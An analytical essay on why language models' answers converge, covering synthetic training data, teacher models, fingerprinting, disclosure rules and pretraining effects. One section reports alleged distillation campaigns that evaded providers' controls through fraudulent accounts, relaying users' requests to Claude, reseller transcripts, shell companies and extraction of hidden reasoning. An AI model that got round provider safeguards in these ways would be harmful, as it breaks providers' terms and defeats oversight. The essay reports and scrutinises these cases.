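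Kang and colleagues also found that the synthetic training text contained a slightly narrower range of words than web text. The word frequencies of web text were closest to those of the test text, yet the mixtures with synthetic text gave better results.

A model's scores can rise while its output narrows, because most tests average over many items and reward one good answer to each. Suppose 95% of a test is common kinds of text and 5% is rare kinds. If training on rephrased data lowers the loss by 0.1 on the common text and raises it by 0.5 on the rare text, the average loss still falls by 0.07. On a multiple-choice benchmark, a model only has to pick the right option, and its score doesn't fall if it can explain that option in only one way. Rephrasing helps with such tests by removing clutter and stating facts in a form close to an exam question, but these changes also remove the differences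 between authors' writing. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on other models' reasoning similarly made its answers much more accurate and much less varied.

The scores in these experiments therefore do not measure how varied the models' answers to open questions would be. But they suggest that developers have little to gain from all using the same rewriter. In *BeyondWeb*, training on text rephrased by models from four families gave average scores within one point of each other. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion, and sometimes did worse.

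Several developers use the same rewritten text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA added 2.1 trillion tokens of web pages to its collection, all rephrased by one Alibaba model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. In NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages made up about 49% of the training text in the first phase and 38% in the second. NVIDIA publishes much of this collection, and other developers build on it. It supplied about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), though that figure includes human-written pages and code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took most of its web text from Nemotron-CC, repeating the synthetic and highest-quality parts several times and leaving out the large medium-quality part.

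Models trained on this collection share both human sources and a rewriter, so they could resemble one another even if their developers never query the same assistant. To separate the two influences, an experimenter could have different models rewrite the same pages, pretrain one copy of a model on each version, and check whether a classifier can tell the copies' answers apart. If it can, the rewriters' habits have survived pretraining; otherwise, the similarity more likely comes from the pages.

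## How much training text comes from other models, and can its origin be shown?

Researchers need to know which model wrote which text to separate a rewriting model's tendencies from the content of the original pages, but few developers publish that information. Generated text reaches a new model in three ways. A developer may openly train on another model's outputs, do so without disclosing it, or download web pages without knowing that a model wrote them.

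### The teachers behind an open dataset

Much of an assistant's training text can come from other models. In Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, all the fine-tuning answers for the Think models came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the preference stage added about 200,000 pairs made with Delta Learning, which contrasts a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's.

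The data for the Instruct models are more mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused them, reproduces the Olmo team's list of components. These are some of them:

| Component | Fine-tuning examples | Preference pairs | Where the component comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 302,406 | 30,248 | Earlier public dataset |
| Tool use | 227,579 | none | New for Olmo 3 |
| Python algorithms | 186,345 | 24,096 | New for Olmo 3 |
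| Precise instruction following | 136,833 | 35,057 | New for Olmo 3 |
| OpenThoughts science | 99,268 | 26,134 | Earlier public dataset |
| OpenAssistant | 7,132 | 493 | Earlier public dataset |
| Instructions written for invented personas | none | 6,667 | Tülu 3 |
| Hard-coded answers | 69 | none | New for Olmo 3 |

WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, supplies about 14% of the fine-tuning examples. OpenAssistant, which human volunteers wrote, supplies 0.3%.

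Even this list does not fully identify the teachers, because it names datasets, not the model that wrote each answer. Karouzos and colleagues mention GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources, and say that a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs. The list also leaves out QwQ-32B and R1, although both influenced the Instruct models, which were fine-tuned from a Think model. The Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on some generated text. Two sets of synthetic mathematics problems made up about 1.1% of the 100 billion tokens that Ettinger and colleagues used at the end of base training.

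Because the data are public, Parikh could search them for "serendipity", the word that the large Olmo model began to give after fine-tuning. It appears in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In the examples that teach the model to use tools, an invented tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity" (21 times). A model wrote that tool's outputs, so its favourite word may have reached Olmo this way. Parikh treats the link as a correlation. A smaller Olmo model never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage, so a few hundred examples are not always enough.

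Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's earlier recipe, has similarly open post-training data, but it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text Meta has not published. A researcher can look for the source of a pattern in Tülu's answers among the fine-tuning examples but cannot rule out that Llama already produced it. Olmo 3 also reused the persona instructions from Tülu 3, and both recipes used GPT models to judge preference pairs. Qiu and colleagues found that the answers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 moved closer in meaning during preference optimisation, and the similar judges are one possible reason. Because the two models come from one institute and have overlapping data, comparing them is a poor substitute for comparing models from two independent companies.

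### Teachers used without permission

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies forbid competitors from training on their models' outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Accusations of such distillation go back to at least January 2025, when the White House adviser David Sacks made one (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*).

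In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September 2026, it extended the accusation to seven companies and gave counts for five of them (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic counted | What Anthropic says the company did with them |
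|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on Claude's reasoning |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answered some Kimi users with Claude, and kept exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned reasoning to train its GLM models |
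| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions to Claude and trained on the replies |

These figures are far larger than the 2.3 million examples behind Olmo 3 Think, but they are counts of exchanges rather than training examples. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected.

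An accusation of this kind consists of three claims: that a particular company sent the requests, that it trained on the answers, and that the training changed its model. Anthropic supports the first claim with matching internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence can be strong, but only the provider can see it, and Anthropic has described the records without publishing them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI also offered no hard evidence when it linked part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

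The evidence that companies trained on the answers is less direct. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's requests contained a fixed instruction to write out all reasoning between tags before answering, a format that is convenient for training data but of little use to an ordinary customer. SenseTime, another of the seven, reportedly used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could have observed the process directly. For most of the others, training is inferred from the pattern of requests.

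The least documented claim is how much the training changed any accused company's model. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the effects of such training on two student models built from the same base and taught by the same kind of teacher. One learned from the teacher's full reasoning, and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers see. The student trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. This shows why companies try to obtain hidden reasoning, but it does not show that the student came to answer open questions like its teacher.

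Hidden reasoning extracted from other models may be a shrinking source of training text. In OpenAI's internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Martindale (2026) argues in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the trade in conversations is harder to stop. Resellers save their customers' exchanges with a model and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts and that MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company. The provider's records then lead to the reseller or its customers, because the company that trains on the text doesn't have to use the model itself.

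The accused companies and their defenders dispute both the facts and the label. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. After US officials accused Moonshot of stealing technology for Kimi K3, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations. Such innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can invent a new architecture and still train it partly on the outputs of another company's model.

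The US government has taken the companies' side. According to ASIS International, a White House memo in April 2026 alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. Fudan University (2026) reports that by May, both houses of Congress were considering bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their defences through an industry body. In September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names six companies and lists American models that some of them allegedly used. China warned of countermeasures.

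The advisory adds little independent confirmation because it gives no evidence for its lists, and one of them cannot be right as written. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But that list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged period and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek may still have used some of the other models, but the lists are too unreliable to show which models were used to train which others.

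If the general allegation about R1 is true, it also affects models whose developers hid nothing. Olmo 3's Think models trained on R1's reasoning, so they would have learned indirectly from whatever R1 had learned from. The Olmo team documented which models' outputs it used, but it had no way to document which models' outputs had been used to train those models.

The alleged campaigns also combine the two proposed causes of homogenisation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, in effect using it as a reward model, and that Zhipu and Xiaomi had it judge the quality of answers. If so, those companies' models would have moved towards Claude's preferences as well as its text, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed.

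### Generated text on the web

A developer that avoids other companies' models will still collect text those models generated when it gathers training data from the web. The most cited figure for how much web content is AI-generated comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI search results and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite found that AI-generated content made up around half of article-style web pages, as Axios reported in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (June 2026). Axios gives no error rate for the detector used to produce the figure.

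The error rate matters because no detector is perfect. If a share *p* of pages is generated, and the detector misses a share *m* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages, the share it reports is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a detector labels 50% of pages as model-written, the real share depends on the detector's error rates. The share would be about 45% if the detector wrongly flagged 10% of human-written pages and missed 2% of model-written ones. It would be about 62% if the detector wrongly flagged 2% and missed 20%. Pages that a person drafted and a model polished make the share harder to estimate because they don't clearly belong in either group.

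The estimate that half of all articles are generated also can't be applied directly to training text, because it leaves out forums, books, code and academic papers, and it counts pages, while developers count tokens. Many developers still train on crawls they saved before chatbots became popular, which contain very little generated text. The amount of generated text a developer keeps also depends on its filters. A filter that removes low-quality marketing pages may remove much of it, but DCLM's filter learned to favour pages that resemble a largely model-written collection, so it might keep more generated text than a random selection would.

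Some developers probably train on more model-written text that they generated deliberately than text that they collected by accident. NVIDIA added 2.1 trillion tokens of model-rephrased text to its collection in a single release. No comparable public figures exist for either kind of text in the training data of the leading commercial assistants.

### What a match between two models proves

Without training records, researchers have to work backwards from a model's behaviour. Suppose that a test finds a match between a suspected student and a suspected teacher. By Bayes' rule,

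odds of copying after the match = odds before × P(match | copying) / P(match | no copying)

A match between two models' outputs is strong evidence that one trained on the other's only if such a match would be rare otherwise. Two models may also match because both trained on WildChat, or on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers. A test can therefore be excellent at recognising a model but poor at showing where its training text came from.

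A classifier trained on model text can show that one model writes like another, but not why. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could almost always tell which of five assistants had written an answer. Given an answer from a sixth, it would have to name one of the five. If it names ChatGPT for most of a new model's answers, the new model writes more like ChatGPT than like the other four. The new model may have learned that style from ChatGPT's outputs, from another model trained on them, or from the web.

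Fingerprints based on single tokens are cheaper. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models short questions in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic that each need only one token in reply. The whole collection of about 326,000 requests cost less than $35. To compare two sets of answers, the method uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' answer probabilities and M is their average, it is

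JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the two models' probabilities are identical and 1 when the models never give the same answer, for example when one always outputs "oak" and the other always outputs "birch".

Bruckner's test checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model, for instance when a customer suspects that a service has swapped in a cheaper one. When the threshold is set so that false matches and missed matches are equally common, each error rate is 7.3%, or 10.6% with only about 120 queries. That is useful for checking one claim about one model, but someone who compared an unidentified model with 164 wrong candidates would expect about twelve false matches (0.073 × 164). Even for a single comparison, if one in twenty suspicions were justified, a match would raise the probability that the suspicion was correct from 5% to about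 40%. Detecting that a model was trained on another's outputs is harder still, because a student resembles its teacher less closely than a model resembles itself.

Parikh shows that shared habits can make models look linked when they aren't. Of the 5,460 pairs among his 105 models, 259 gave the same uncommon answers more often than chance would predict. But models that avoid the most common answer usually choose the runner-up, so two such models will often agree on an answer like "mustard" without any link between them. Once Parikh accounted for how often each model avoids the common answer and how rare its alternatives tend to be, no pair stood out.

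He did find a connection between models in the same family. For 56 of the 93 models with a relative in the study, the most similar model was a relative, while the shared habits alone would predict about 43. But relatives share pretraining text, post-training data and teachers, so the result shows common ancestry but not which of these makes them similar. Finding no match between two particular models also proves little, because 96 questions yield few rare answers for any pair to share.

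Researchers who have the weights of two models can compare the models' internal states. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives each model a set of short texts to continue. At several depths in the network, it converts the model's internal state into a ranking of likely next tokens and keeps the top twenty. Two models with similar lists probably descend from the same weights, as when one company fine-tunes another's open model. This helps to distinguish shared weights from shared training text. The method cannot be used on commercial assistants whose weights are secret, and it might show no match between a teacher and a student with a different base model, even if the student had trained on millions of the teacher's answers.

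The most popular evidence of training on another model's outputs is a model misidentifying itself, such as a Chinese assistant that introduces itself as Claude. The model may have learned this from Claude's answers, or from web pages where people quote Claude. The reply can also be true. If Moonshot and DeepSeek passed users' requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some users who thought they were talking to Kimi or DeepSeek received Claude's own words. A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. Developers can filter out examples that mention other developers, as the Olmo team did. They can also teach a model facts such as its own name with only a few dozen hard-coded answers of the kind in Dolci.

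Because of relaying, researchers who query a model through its company's service or a reseller may unknowingly compare Claude with Claude. Anthropic says DeepSeek's relaying was limited to certain coding tools, so short questions about trees and cheeses probably weren't relayed, but queries in studies of coding agents may have been. Researchers can avoid this by running downloaded weights on their own computers.

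Similar behaviour is stronger evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs when there is also evidence of access to those outputs. Yang and colleagues found that a version of Kimi-K2 used tools much as Claude does, though two companies could achieve this independently. Anthropic reports 3.4 million exchanges in which Moonshot targeted tool use and agents' reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the exchanges affected Kimi-K2. Together, the findings make it more plausible that Kimi-K2 inherited some behaviour from Claude. The exchanges would still have to have taken place in time to be used in the model's training, and Moonshot has not published its training data.

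A mark planted in a model's answers would be better evidence of where training text came from than any of the model's natural habits. The three US agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, mainly to make the answers less useful. If a provider sent an odd but harmless phrase only to suspicious accounts, and a competitor's model later used it, the match would be hard to explain by pretraining or a common teacher. Even then, the competitor might have bought the text from someone else.

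### What developers have to disclose

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that have put a new general-purpose model on the market since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, following a template from the European Commission. The template requires the company to state whether it generated synthetic data for training, or had someone generate it, and to name the models on the market that it used.

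Honest answers to the template would reveal many teacher models that companies do not currently disclose. But the template does not require companies to report how many tokens each teacher generated, at what stage the model trained on them, or which examples they were. Generated text that a company downloads by accident falls under web crawling, where the company must list the most heavily used domains but not the origin of individual pages. Transcripts bought from a reseller might not count as data the company generated. And a company that secretly used a competitor's model would have to admit it in a public document.

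Open projects such as Olmo 3 publish far more than the law requires, including the training examples themselves. Developers of commercial assistants leave out, among other things, how much of the training text was generated by other models, what instructions those teacher models were given, what rules were used to discard answers, and which earlier models the teachers were built from or trained on.

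These gaps make it impossible to assign an observed habit to a source. Suppose that two companies' assistants both use a certain stock phrase in 40% of their answers. If a model simply learns the average of its training text, the frequency of the phrase is

q = s t + (1 − s) h

where *s* is the generated share of the text, *t* is how often the teacher uses the phrase and *h* is how often people do. A *q* of 40% could mean that half the text came from a teacher that uses the phrase 75% of the time and the rest from people who use it 5% of the time. It could equally mean that all the text came from a teacher that uses it 40% of the time, or that the company chose human text in which it is already that common. Outsiders can measure *q*, but they know neither *s* nor *t*, and *h* depends on which human text the company selected. Collecting more answers from the two assistants gives a more precise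 *q* and leaves the other three unknown.

With open data, a researcher can change *s* directly. Parikh proposes to fine-tune two copies of an open base model, one with the synthetic examples that contain "serendipity" and one without them. If only the first copy adopts the word, those examples are the cause. Only the companies that make the large commercial assistants could run such a test on them.

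## How much of the likeness comes from pretraining?

Two assistants can pick up the same habit even if their developers have never used the same judge or trained on another model's answers. Pretraining on the web is like distillation from a common teacher, because developers collect many of the same pages and their base models learn similar probabilities from them. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as close relatives because all of them learned from the web, directly or through other models' text.

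One objection to attributing the likeness to pretraining is that base models give varied answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared repeated answers to 59 survey questions by the share of words that two answers had in common. The average was 0.076 for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 0.368 for the post-trained version. For a large Olmo 3 model, the averages were 0.087 and 0.274.

A base model can rank one answer first and still give it rarely. Suppose that two base models both complete "time is a" with "river" 20% of the time, "thief" 10% of the time, and seventy other images 1% of the time each. Their answers match only 5.7% of the time. If post-training cubes each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, both models answer "river" 88% of the time, and their answers match 79% of the time. In this example, post-training makes the models' answers much more alike, and pretraining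 determines which answer they agree on.

If the second model instead starts with "thief" at 20% and "river" at 10%, the same sharpening leaves the two models matching only 19% of the time. So if post-training only sharpens, an assistant's most likely answer should be the same as its base model's, and base models that differ in their most likely answer should become assistants that give different answers.

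### What a little fine-tuning brings out

Fortier and colleagues examined when in training answers become uniform. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to two Olmo 3 and two Tülu 3 models and collected 50 answers per request at each stage. The table gives the average embedding similarity between a model's own answers.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
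|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the convergence is already present after supervised fine-tuning. This fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request that express different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The Tülu models are at or just above that level after supervised fine-tuning, and most of their rise above it came with preference optimisation. The scores also measure how much each model repeats itself, and the table excludes base models because they need special prompts to answer requests.

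The ranking of requests by how uniform their answers were changed little from one training stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. This suggests that the later stages mostly strengthen an existing pattern, though some requests simply leave less room for variety.

To see what fine-tuning contributes, the team trained the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that Claude had written. The metaphors used the format "[topic] is a [image]" but included none of the five test topics or the images the team expected for them. The model still had clear favourite images for most topics. When the training metaphors used a less common format ("Like [image], [topic] is"), the favourites were similar but less dominant.

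Adding one metaphor for each topic changed how often the favourites appeared. The earlier figures came from LoRA training. The table shows a repeat of the experiment in which the team trained the whole model.

| Topic and favourite image | Format only | One example of the favourite added | One food image added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
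| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The model never used the food images, such as nostalgia as a cupcake, so Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a convergence but cannot introduce one. Yet the cupcake example cut the share of photographs from 79% to 32%, so a single unusual example can make a model use its favourite image less often, even if the model never adopts the new one.

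Fine-tuning can also introduce an answer, since the food image for time took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies. One mechanism could produce both this result and the river's rise from 57% to 90% after one example. That rise multiplied the river's odds by about 6.8. The same factor would raise an image that starts at 1% to only 6%. An image that starts at one in 10,000 would rise to 0.07%, which would probably not show up in 100 answers. But if each copy multiplies the odds by 6.8, five copies would raise that image to 59%. Real training won't follow this rule exactly, but amplifying a common answer and introducing a rare one may differ only in how many examples they need.

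Commercial training sets are large enough to supply those examples. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data are more than 2,000 times the size of the set in this experiment, so an answer can appear hundreds of times and still be a tiny part of the whole, as "serendipity" was in the data Parikh searched. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one base model and one kind of request, and did not test broad changes to the fine-tuning data.

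### Prompting base models directly

If the favourites come from pretraining, a suitable prompt should make a model produce them without fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues tried three prompts on the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3. The basic prompt was an unfinished sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The second put three well-known metaphors before it. The third imitated an assistant by adding "Sure! Happy to help." to the basic prompt.

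The basic prompt gave varied answers, some of which compared time to a rubber band or a worm. The other two gave much more uniform ones, and the assistant prompt had the strongest effect. These were the most common images under the assistant prompt:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
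| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

The three base models agreed on doubt and language, and their images for hope were closely related. This is good evidence that models share some favourites before post-training. They disagreed on nostalgia and, more strikingly, on time. Llama's image for time was the river in 87% of answers and Olmo's was the thief in 85%, so their answers could match in at most 24% of cases.

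That disagreement seems to disappear after post-training. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor for time from each of their four post-trained models at each stage, and all twelve use a river. Three of these come from the Olmo model whose base version preferred to call time a thief. If post-training had preserved the base model's preferences, the chance of all three using a river would be at most 0.15³, or about 0.3%. The prompts for the base and post-trained models were worded differently, which may explain part of the change. Even so, the best-known case of convergence does not seem to come from strengthening a preference that all base models already had.

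Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several competing favourite images, and that different prompts or fine-tuning data bring out different ones. This is plausible, but it weakens the case that pretraining fully explains the likeness. If Olmo's base model could have become an assistant that prefers either the thief or the river, something later in training must explain why it ended up with the same image as other assistants.

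The examples in the prompt also influence the result. With three common metaphors as examples, Llama's base model chose the river 82% of the time. With three less conventional ones, the river's share fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 images. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar effect when it asked models to list properties of abstract concepts. When the extra examples were chosen to emphasise one kind of property, base models' answers shifted towards that kind by 6 to 8 percentage points, about twice as much as post-trained models' answers did.

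Another weakness of the assistant prompt is that "Sure! Happy to help." is how a chatbot begins an answer, so a base model trained on chatbot text may continue as a chatbot would. All three base models are recent enough to have been trained on such text. Fortier and colleagues note that Qwen3 needed the least prompting to give uniform answers, possibly because its pretraining data contained more text in the style of instructions and answers. A favourite answer that appears in these base models may therefore come from human writing or from older assistants.

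Word frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which words models favour. Pretraining could still explain these preferences, because a model learns which word fits a particular context. "Thief" could be rare overall and still be a likely way to complete a metaphor about time.

### Does post-training change the favourites?

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tests the sharpening account by comparing how well models predict people's responses. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. If post-training only made models more decisive, their top answers would stay the same and match human responses at least as often as before. They matched less often, so post-training must also have changed some top answers.

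The same kind of change appears in what models recommend. Researchers use the term "generative monoculture" for output that is less varied than a model's training data. The variety of a whole training set is hard to measure, so Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, used base models as a stand-in. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. A language model extracted the key terms, which they sorted into 48 topics.

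Post-training made models mention renewable energy much more often, and nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems less often. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those for a small base model. The paper describes this as almost 50 times more likely, which confuses odds with probabilities. If the base model mentioned renewable energy in 5% of its answers, 45 times the odds would mean about 70%, or 14 times as often. Some of the increase also comes from the difference in model size.

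Questions about poverty and homelessness gave a similar result. After post-training, answers mentioned universal basic income and job retraining more often, and pension reform and changes to the rules for landlords less often. The average embedding distance between key terms fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

This is evidence that post-training moves models from different companies towards some of the same recommendations, but the statistical model estimates one average effect for all eight families, so individual families may have moved by different amounts. Post-trained models also gave shorter and more technical answers, which leave less room for secondary topics. If renewable energy was already the base models' most common topic, sharpening alone would make it more common. Checking whether any topic overtook one that was more common in the base model would test for more than sharpening.

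Pretraining has a stronger influence on other traits. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing a high number. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, and ran each combination three times to produce twelve models. They grouped these models by base model and by dataset, and measured how well each grouping separated the patterns of bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014.

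The base model therefore mattered more than the fine-tuning data, and the team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. But even 0.104 is a weak separation. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining text. The team also used LoRA, which may leave more of the base model's behaviour intact than full fine-tuning would.

In Sun and colleagues' experiments on style, by contrast, the teacher model mattered far more than the base model. Both results can be true if fine-tuning data mostly determine how a model writes and pretraining has more influence on how it judges. If so, a single percentage for pretraining's contribution would hide this difference.

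### Models that have hardly seen the modern web

A model trained on old writing offers another test, because its training data contains almost no chatbot text. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The project's release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

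The team trained talkie to be an assistant by first fine-tuning it on examples drawn from historical etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. After this second stage, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles". The judge is the most likely source of the habit, because talkie's pretraining text is very unlikely to have contained modern list articles. However, this is one informal observation, and some of the historical manuals may also have used lists.

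Yet talkie's writing still has some of the modern style. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people did between 1831 and 1930, and trained a classifier to distinguish real historical prose from language models' imitations. On a scale where 100 means indistinguishable from real prose, talkie's base model scored 32.6, its post-trained version 32.1, and GPT-6 Astra 23.7. They conclude that no model fully escapes "a shared LLM style".

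A low score means that a text differs from real prose, not that it resembles other models' output. The result might mean that generating text one token at a time leaves traces whatever the training data. But Talkie learned from scanned pages with many transcription errors, and its base model often failed to follow the tasks, so its text may be unlike both real prose and other models' output. GPT-4.1's score on the same measure rose from 11.9 as released to 88.4 after the team fine-tuned it, so pretraining on the modern web does not permanently determine a model's style.

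### Similar representations and similar answers

People sometimes support the pretraining account with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input such as a sentence or picture. Two networks have similar representations if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other.

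Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of large networks inflate the usual similarity scores. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which can look similar by chance when researchers test too few inputs. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers often compare every pair of layers and report only the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and recalculated the score many times. If *s* is the real score and τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

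max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

A score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For CKA, a measure of overall structure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of local structure, which compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two networks. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

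*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting for taking the best match over all layers can by itself remove the trend in overall structure, which leaves the broader hypothesis open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures of local and overall structure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them may not be due to scale alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

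These results don't show that language models give the same answers. Much of the evidence compares language models with vision models, which cannot answer a request for a metaphor. Two language models could both place "river" and "thief" near "time" and still choose different metaphors for time, because the choice also depends on how the later layers turn the representation into probabilities. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had similar representations mainly in the layers that process the input, and that the similarity did not extend to the steps that produce a decision. Untrained models with random parameters were even more alike than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 versus 0.612), so some of the similarity must come from the architecture.

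### An experiment that would separate the causes

Extending Itzhak and colleagues' design could separate the effects of pretraining from those of teachers and judges. An experimenter would pretrain several base models with the same architecture, fine-tune copies of each on different teachers' answers, and then train those copies further with different judges. Most of the base models should learn only from text written before 2022, which contains very little chatbot writing because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

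The experiment could use four base models, three sources of example answers and three treatments by judges:

| Stage | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Half of a pre-2022 web collection; the other half; historical text; recent web text |
| Example answers | Written by people before 2022; written by teacher A; written by teacher B |
| Preference optimisation | None; judge C; judge D |

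This gives 36 combinations, or 108 models with three runs of each. The experimenter would give all of them the same open requests and measure content and form separately. Comparing models that share only a teacher with models that share nothing would show the teacher's effect, and the same comparison would work for judges and base models. The design would also show whether the causes reinforce one another. If a shared teacher reduced the distance between two models by 0.05 and a shared judge by 0.03, but the two together reduced it by 0.12, the extra 0.04 would come from their interaction.

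The two halves of the web collection matter because competing companies' models have learned from the same kind of text, not just the same pages. If models trained on different halves are much more alike than a web model and a historical one, their shared habits probably come from modern web writing in general. The recent web text would then show how much chatbot writing adds to the likeness. Also measuring how much each model repeats itself would keep the experimenter from mistaking less variety within models for convergence between them.

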